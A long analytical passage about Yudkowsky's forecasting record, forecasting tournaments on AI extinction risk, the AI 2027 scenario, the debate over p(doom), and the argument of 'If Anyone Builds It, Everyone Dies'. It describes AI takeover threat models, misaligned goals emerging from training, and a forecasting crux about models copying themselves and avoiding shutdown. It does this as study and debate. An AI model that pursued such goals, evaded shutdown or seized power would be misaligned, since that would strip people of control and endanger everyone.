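Yudkowsky had made a better forecast at 17, which Garfinkel doesn't mention. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), an email to someone Fortune magazine had interviewed, he predicted that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, would come in about 2025. He estimated that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of the day performed 10^12. With computing power doubling every 18 months, computers would need about 17 doublings, or 25 years, to catch up. After that, computers would do the research themselves. Each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long,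 and all the remaining doublings (18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on) would take three years in total. In an essay from the same year, included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he used a similar calculation to arrive at 2021.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the email that human history would end in less than thirty years, which has not happened. But by 2025 AI was writing much of the software that AI companies use, so a simple extrapolation from hardware came much closer than the forecast he made five years later, when he had his own AI design. This fits Garfinkel's suspicion that Yudkowsky tends to overrate his insights into AI.

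Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disliked the post. He compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's old school essays, and recalled that when he was at school he thought any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He also pointed out that Garfinkel had left out the sentence after the 2001 forecast, in which the institute called the date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky has long disowned this material, and his website describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

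Another commenter answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. Habryka replied that someone who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. That is true, but it is unclear how much Yudkowsky learned from this one. Garfinkel had read Yudkowsky's accounts of his early errors and found that Yudkowsky mostly explained why he took so long to see that alignment was difficult. Yudkowsky didn't discuss why he was so sure about dates. The guide for programmers may also have been written too late for the disclaimer to cover it.

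Habryka pointed to one passage that comes closer. In a dialogue he wrote before Garfinkel's post, Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning himself, who in 1999 predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and an AI beyond human control by 2020. He accepts that the futurist was plainly wrong, but says it is unreasonable to hold the young man to modern standards because almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999. A critic in the comments replied that Hanson had proposed betting on scientific theories as early as 1990. The dialogue shows that Garfinkel went too far in suggesting that Yudkowsky had never publicly acknowledged these failures. But in the dialogue Yudkowsky doesn't ask whether the same habit of mind might be affecting his forecasts about AI.

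Garfinkel rejected the comparison with school essays. Very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade, help to found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working there. The forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one, since both predict near-certain doom from a technology that is about to arrive. This makes the example relevant, although one forecast from 1999 is still weak evidence about a man who was 42 when Garfinkel wrote.

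### What Garfinkel conceded

Three of the other examples are less clear-cut: Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden takeoff, his use of coherence arguments, and his treatment of the early case for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom was around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to support such a figure. Habryka still accepted all three positions, put the chance of doom above 50%, and thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. Readers therefore have to judge the arguments before counting these examples as mistakes, and those who can do so have less need to know whom to trust.

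In the original post, Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked", said that a complete survey would be more flattering, and gave himself a 50% chance of having to correct something. After the discussion, he wrote that it would be fair to call his main claim under-supported, because he had listed bad forecasts without weighing them against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. While reading old papers and mailing lists, Garfinkel had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He had used the first examples that came to mind, then realised that he couldn't show they were typical. Comments by Habryka and Rohin Shah had also shown him a more favourable reading of the coherence arguments, and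 he thought he might drop that example.

He still thought the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of it. If Hugh Everett were alive, he wouldn't automatically be the best person to ask whether many worlds is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some people are early because they need less evidence to be convinced.

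Several commenters had stressed how many people Yudkowsky had persuaded to work on AI risk. Garfinkel agreed that this had probably done a lot of good, but didn't think it made Yudkowsky's estimates more reliable. He imagined a case in which Yudkowsky had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into the same people's heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his judgement would be just as good.

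### Following someone's ideas or their numbers

Richard Ngo, whose comment began the longest of these exchanges, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and that many people rely on him too much, but he still downvoted the post. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Most people with cleaner records, he argued, have them because they never made a big claim. He thought that if readers reward caution, they will end up following people who follow others, and nobody will listen to those who have new ideas. For Ngo, the main reason to defer on such large questions is to find out which ideas to take seriously, and the exact probabilities matter much less.

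Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually accurate credences. By 2022 nearly everyone in his community took AI risk seriously, so the remaining question was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

A simplified case shows how far the two positions are compatible. Suppose that one in ten new warnings about the end of the world is sound, and that a man tells you he is 95% sure of his latest one. You think he is equally likely to be discerning or an alarmist. A discerning person warns of 80% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones, while an alarmist warns of 80% of both. Years ago he was the first to warn of a danger that everyone now accepts. This doesn't help you tell which he is, because both types warn of 80% of real dangers. He has also raised one false alarm. An alarmist is four times as likely to do that,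 so the probability that he is discerning falls from 50% to 20%. His latest warning should then raise your credence in the danger from 10% to only about 12%.

Now suppose you discover two imaginary dangers that he examined and dismissed. A discerning person is four times as likely as an alarmist to dismiss each one, so the probability that he is discerning rises to 80%, and his warning should now raise your credence to about 22%. Garfinkel's selection matters because dismissals can change the result this much. He lists alarms that Yudkowsky raised, and nobody in the discussion counted the scares that Yudkowsky had looked into and rejected. You shouldn't adopt the man's figure of 95% in either version, but 22% is more than twice your starting credence, which is a good reason to study his argument. One commenter proposed much the same policy for Yudkowsky. The commenter thought nobody in the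 world was better to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, and advised moving towards his credences without adopting them, concluding that "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance is 99%.

Shah argued that numbers matter more than Ngo allowed, at least to people who have to make decisions now. A grant to prevent a pandemic from killing everyone achieves its purpose only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 50%, the grant loses half its value. At 95%, Ngo's guess at Yudkowsky's real opinion, it keeps a twentieth of its value. At 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand, it keeps one ten-thousandth.

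Ngo answered that a funder who borrows this one number misuses Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky also seems to believe that extra money for AI safety would achieve very little. Ngo preferred to defer to whole worldviews. A funder would divide the budget among them and spend each share according to that worldview. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) develops this proposal and argues that combining policies in this way avoids problems, such as deferring too much, that come from combining credences directly. If Yudkowsky's worldview has a tenth of the budget, it makes little difference whether he is 90% or 45% sure of his main claims, since he would probably recommend the same projects.

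Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but someone still has to set each worldview's share of the budget. Cutting a share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, and Shah thought the accuracy of a person's past beliefs was relevant to that choice, so Garfinkel's evidence still matters under Ngo's scheme. The scheme also suits funders better than ordinary readers, who are deciding what to believe. *Dangers of deference*, a LessWrong post from September 2022, points out that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't update it correctly on new evidence. Someone who has adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty in this way won't know which developments in AI ought to reduce it.

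### The olympiad forecast

Garfinkel chose only forecasts that reflected badly on Yudkowsky. One forecast later went in Yudkowsky's favour. He gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave 8%. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), an AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano had studied past problems and medal thresholds before choosing his figure, while Yudkowsky had spent less time on the question. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

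The stake was what Christiano called epistemic credit, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, the base-2 logarithm of 2, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

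Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions under which the model succeeded that July. It had two 4.5-hour sessions, like the human contestants, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. The deadline was ambiguous for an online prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025 rather than before that summer's contest. Christiano wanted to use the stricter condition. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

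Yudkowsky was closer to the truth, but Christiano's figure was unusually low. One commenter thought in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and another gave 30%. The market stood at 58% before a bettor pushed it down to 40%. By Christiano's rule, the commenter who said 30% beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, almost the same margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Christiano had also warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous.

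The result is also little evidence about the fault Garfinkel described, excessive confidence in dramatic outcomes, because Yudkowsky gave this outcome only about one chance in six. Testing his near-certainties would require a number of resolved forecasts that he made with high confidence, and he rarely makes such forecasts. He has written that naming particular years harms clear thinking, and that any probabilities he stated might be worse than his intuitions. He and Christiano did look for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a bolder prediction. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the end of the world.

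## Forecasting tournaments and probabilities of extinction

Yudkowsky has a detailed theory of how advanced AI would behave, but he has made few high-confidence forecasts that were later scored. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, have made hundreds of forecasts that other people scored, mostly about geopolitical events within the next year or so, but few of them have a theory of AI. Someone who can't judge the arguments about extinction might reasonably side with the people whose probabilities have been accurate before. In 2022 researchers put superforecasters and specialists on the same teams for several months to see whether they would come to agree.

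### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate or existential risk in general. They first gave probabilities on their own, then debated them in teams, which wrote up the main reasons on each side.

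Ordinary tournaments pay people for accuracy once the outcomes are known, but a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had pointed out this problem a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), and Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock helped to lead the tournament. For distant questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points by predicting what other participants will say. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

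The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

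Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, whereas the ideal Bayesians of Aumann's theorem would have come to agree. In the tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no result is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only on long-range questions and overestimated how worried the others would be.

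The first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the end of the century. The second finding is awkward for the worried participants, but the superforecasters were just as unwilling to change their minds.

### Whether to defer to the result

Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

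The estimates may also depend on how people are asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and the superforecasters were used to probabilities, but nobody tested this.

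Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. If people with this skill also tend to be more accurate about the distant future, the finding favours the sceptics. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, considered whether to defer to the tournament's forecasters. He usually thinks it is acceptable to overrule experts who have bad incentives or don't understand probability, but neither exception applied here. He also wishes that people who reject vaccines would defer to experts, and felt he could hardly exempt himself.

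An account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, made Alexander less willing to defer. McCluskey had met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The debate covered dozens of questions, so hardly anyone had time for the main points of dispute. Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median. He reasonably gave the forecasts less weight after learning that the arguments behind them were poor, although he had learned this mainly from a participant who shared his worries.

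Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were more reliable than the experts. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so by Bayes' theorem it would multiply the odds in favour of the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Anyone who wants to know which group to trust has to look at questions that resolve sooner.

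### Scoring the near-term questions

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual result on each of three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

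| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters' is far lower. The four results are not independent, because all of them depended largely on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the ratio for a single result, between two and four, is a safer guide.

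Across all the questions, which also covered energy, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply slow to expect change. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was about 0.01 million. Both groups easily beat members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

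The researchers had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about extinction. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. So proven calibration, the main reason to prefer the superforecasters, gives little guidance on AI extinction. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

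### Worried and unworried forecasters

The tournament might have failed to change minds because people were distracted or misunderstood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by recruiting 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the unworried were superforecasters. The worried were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

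The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. The unworried group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worried participants who lowered their estimates credited politicians' new attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than anything their opponents had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

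The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. Suppose a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25% thinks of an event she gives a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates still average 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer should narrow the 23-point gap between a typical pair, one from each group, by only about one percentage point.

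The two groups agreed more closely on some other questions than on their headline forecasts. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the unworried group a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the unworried group's was 2450.

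The unworried group started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that humans wiped out many large mammals on most continents, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement in 2008, with fewer people and less careful records. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since peers may notice new evidence, but it also means that agreement among 11 people should not be counted as 11 independent judgments.

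### Todd's comparison over 18 months

More recent forecasts show the same pattern as the 2025 scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' predictions with the previous year and a half of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

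Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours, and it had done so by the spring.

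Forecasters were most wrong about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

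Company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, and anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look accurate over 18 months in which progress sped up. In the decades before, the same habit would often have produced wrong forecasts, as the superforecasters of 2022 remembered. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Still, the comparison refutes the common assumption that the heads of AI companies were exaggerating wildly and that detached observers would be closer to the truth.

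### From speed to risk

A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities, such as when a machine would win at mathematics, may still be right that people will keep it under control. But the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does think the danger depends on how fast those abilities grow. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gives a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

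Suppose an expert with these views used to think rapid progress was 20% likely and now thinks it is 90% likely. Ignoring scenarios between slow and rapid progress, the expert's estimate of catastrophe rises from 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. That increase is large and important for governments. But even certainty about rapid progress would raise the estimate only to 10%, far below the near-certainty of doom that Yudkowsky defends. The remaining difference depends on whether people can make AI safe, which benchmark scores don't measure.

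Superforecasters have already corrected some of their views on how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did over nine months. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Their apparent willingness to learn from evidence counts in their favour. But they had underestimated AI partly because they assumed that things change slowly, and the unworried group relied on the same assumption when it judged rapid extinction unlikely. Anyone who relied heavily on that assumption should be less confident in both conclusions, though the error doesn't show that the opposite assumption is right.

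### AI 2027 as a test

People worried about AI risk have produced at least one forecast detailed enough to check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate research and then surpass and overthrow humanity. Its authors include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander. They chose 2027 as a plausible year for the takeoff, though they didn't think it was more likely than not to happen by then.

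The story was accompanied by a statistical model that relied partly on METR's measure of time horizon, the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, on the grounds that an AI able to do month-long projects may need few new skills to do year-long ones.

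In the second version, if the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. An AI that begins with 15-minute tasks and needs ten doublings reaches 256-hour tasks in about 33 months. If it began with 14-second tasks, it would need six more doublings but only about eight more months. With steady five-month doublings, those six would take 30 months.

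A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). He argues that the authors gave poor reasons for accelerating growth, that their supposedly steady version wasn't really exponential, and that their projections left out important variables. He was most bothered that people were basing life decisions on a model he considered shoddy.

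The authors took the criticism well, as titotal acknowledges. Lifland read the critique before publication and released an updated model, which titotal thought answered some but not most of his objections. Lifland still called the model the "least bad" one available, and said that publishing it let others see where the estimates came from. A commenter asked titotal which less shoddy model people should base decisions on instead. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response, accepts the objection to the accelerating curve but defends the use of imperfect models. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

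In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that, overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI to earn $18 billion a year, and it earned about $20 billion. Most of their descriptions proved accurate, including one of AI assistants that could order food or book things online but struggled to attract users.

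They also admitted an error in a graph they had shared. METR's measurements were moving at about two-thirds of the pace of the graph's curve, but at almost exactly the pace of the curve their model should have produced. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the overall figure to about 75%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would become 44 months, ending in late 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later date because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. But the blogger wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November 2026 their group predicted that an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would arrive in 2027.

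People who grade their own forecasts can be generous, and the overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. If each counts separately, the average for 2025 is 75% instead of about 65%. Still, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction predicted progress only moderately too fast, while superforecasters and most AI researchers predicted it much too slow. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. This doesn't show that the accelerating curve was right, because the authors may have judged the pace well for reasons the model didn't capture. No one has yet been able to test the part of the story in which AI turns on people.

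### Whether p(doom) means anything

People in the AI industry call their probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI their p(doom). The term became widely known in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure lends authority to a wild claim by sounding scientific, although no data support it. She also gave his deadline as 2030, not a decade away, an example of how a precise-sounding number can lose its conditions when people repeat it.

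Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares these figures with Tetlock's rules for a useful forecast, which are to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is of little use when the event is human extinction, because no one would be left to check the forecast. Harford also doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells the story of a computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, knowing that p(doom) is 10% doesn't help anyone decide what to guard against.

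Some forecasts of disaster have deadlines. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a perhaps 20% chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally. If the year passes without this happening, the evidence will favor someone who gave it almost no chance over Shlegeris by a factor of about 1/0.8, or 1.25. One such year would prove little, but five in a row with the same forecast would raise the factor to about three.

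AI systems now make forecasts of this kind as well. By July 2026 the best had roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models was a 0.47% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The human experts' median for 2050 was 2%. But Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) points out that it is unclear how far the models' skill carries over to unusual questions. The models also learned from human writing, including a great deal of argument about p(doom), so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on it.

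Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most systematic case against these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts similar cases, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no theory describes AI and society that exactly. That leaves personal judgement, which they think people mistake for measurement when it is given as a number. They argue that governments must justify burdensome restrictions to the public, and that an expert's hunch is not enough to do so.

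A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because the usual scores are hardly affected by mistakes about very unlikely events. If an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who always says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten. On average, her Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who says 0.1% by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. She could answer hundreds of such questions before anyone noticed. The tournament's two medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a similar factor.

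The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning. Other replies were more useful. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who tends to be right. A reader of the original essay pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI are likely to *increase* the risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented future.

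The main reply is that a government can't avoid having an estimate, because any decision it makes will make sense only if the risk lies within some range. Suppose a safety rule costs $80 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, since 0.001 × 0.1 × $800 trillion = $80 billion. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not it states a number.

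A refusal may also mean that officials doubt the rule would work, so one can't infer a single hidden p(doom) from a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to choose policies that would do some good across the range of plausible estimates. The cheap rule nearly meets this standard. One unworried participant in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

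The case for expensive measures, by contrast, depends on how likely catastrophe is. If a long halt to AI development cost $8 trillion and halved the risk, it would be worth the cost only if the chance of catastrophe were above 2%. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the expert panel of 2026 put it at 5%. Anyone who wants such a halt, or opposes it because the risk is too small, is relying on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. They have to defend that number with arguments about AI, because no forecaster's record can yet support it.

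## The argument and reception of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents Yudkowsky's case about AI to the general public. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, every human being on Earth will die. It became a bestseller immediately. The institute avoids giving a probability, but Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the institute's figure at around 95% to 99%.

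The book uses the Sequences' way of arguing more fully than any other public work. The authors take an inside view, illustrate it with parables, and accept their conclusion although most experts don't share it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and reject the book's conclusion, say it comes closer than any other text to a canonical case for AI doom.

### From intelligence to extinction

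Yudkowsky and Soares begin by claiming that intelligence gave humans their power over other species. In one parable, gods who each sponsor a family of species play a game, and two million years ago the hominid-god announces that he has nearly won. The other gods are baffled, because his apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god can't see which part of an ape's body would make the rocket fuel for a trip to the moon. Nobody could have listed the powers of human intelligence by examining an ape, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could list the powers of a mind far beyond ours either.

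Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that companies grow AIs rather than craft them. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody understands the finished numbers well enough to write a goal into them by hand. Since training rewards systems that find ways around obstacles, they expect it to produce systems that want things, in the sense that a chess program wants to win. A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes objects that they never establish this step.

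*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* then argues, as Yudkowsky did in the Sequences, that an AI's goals will differ from what its developers intended, and that few such goals leave room for people, who use resources and could be a threat. The book argues that an AI with strange purposes would no more create a world of flourishing humans than we would make sure our houses contain a prime number of stones. It also responds to readers who hope that the AI would employ people, trade with them, keep them as pets or leave them alone.

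Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI and would have only one chance to avoid it. Engineers can practise on weak systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to take over, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that halts AI progress for decades. Nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and research into more efficient training would be illegal. The signatories would bomb a rogue state's data centres if necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Alexander thinks this is about the right response if the book's assumptions are correct, and compares it to existing arms control. He would have liked to read more about how to get the major powers to agree.

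### Evolution as a model of training

The book's main evidence that training produces the wrong wants is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it did so by giving people hunger, a sex drive, a liking for status and many other drives that tended to lead to children at the time, rather than a single wish to have as many descendants as possible. Today people use contraception, join monasteries and devote their lives to quantum gravity. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured couldn't have predicted any of this. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky used evolution to warn against expecting humane solutions from an inhuman process. The book uses it as a model of AI training, so the argument now depends on how alike the two processes are.

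Yudkowsky and Soares apply the model to Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly forever. With one small complication, it prefers artificial partners, as some men prefer cartoon characters to real women, so it kills all humans. With a further complication, strings of gibberish satisfy it more than any conversation does, much as opioids affect people. In the last version, it likes its partners angry, for no reason anyone could have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, and they expect the real one to involve many complications at once.

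Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the 2023 post on Yudkowsky's errors, reviewed the book and attacked the analogy in detail. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him point by point on the Effective Altruism Forum.

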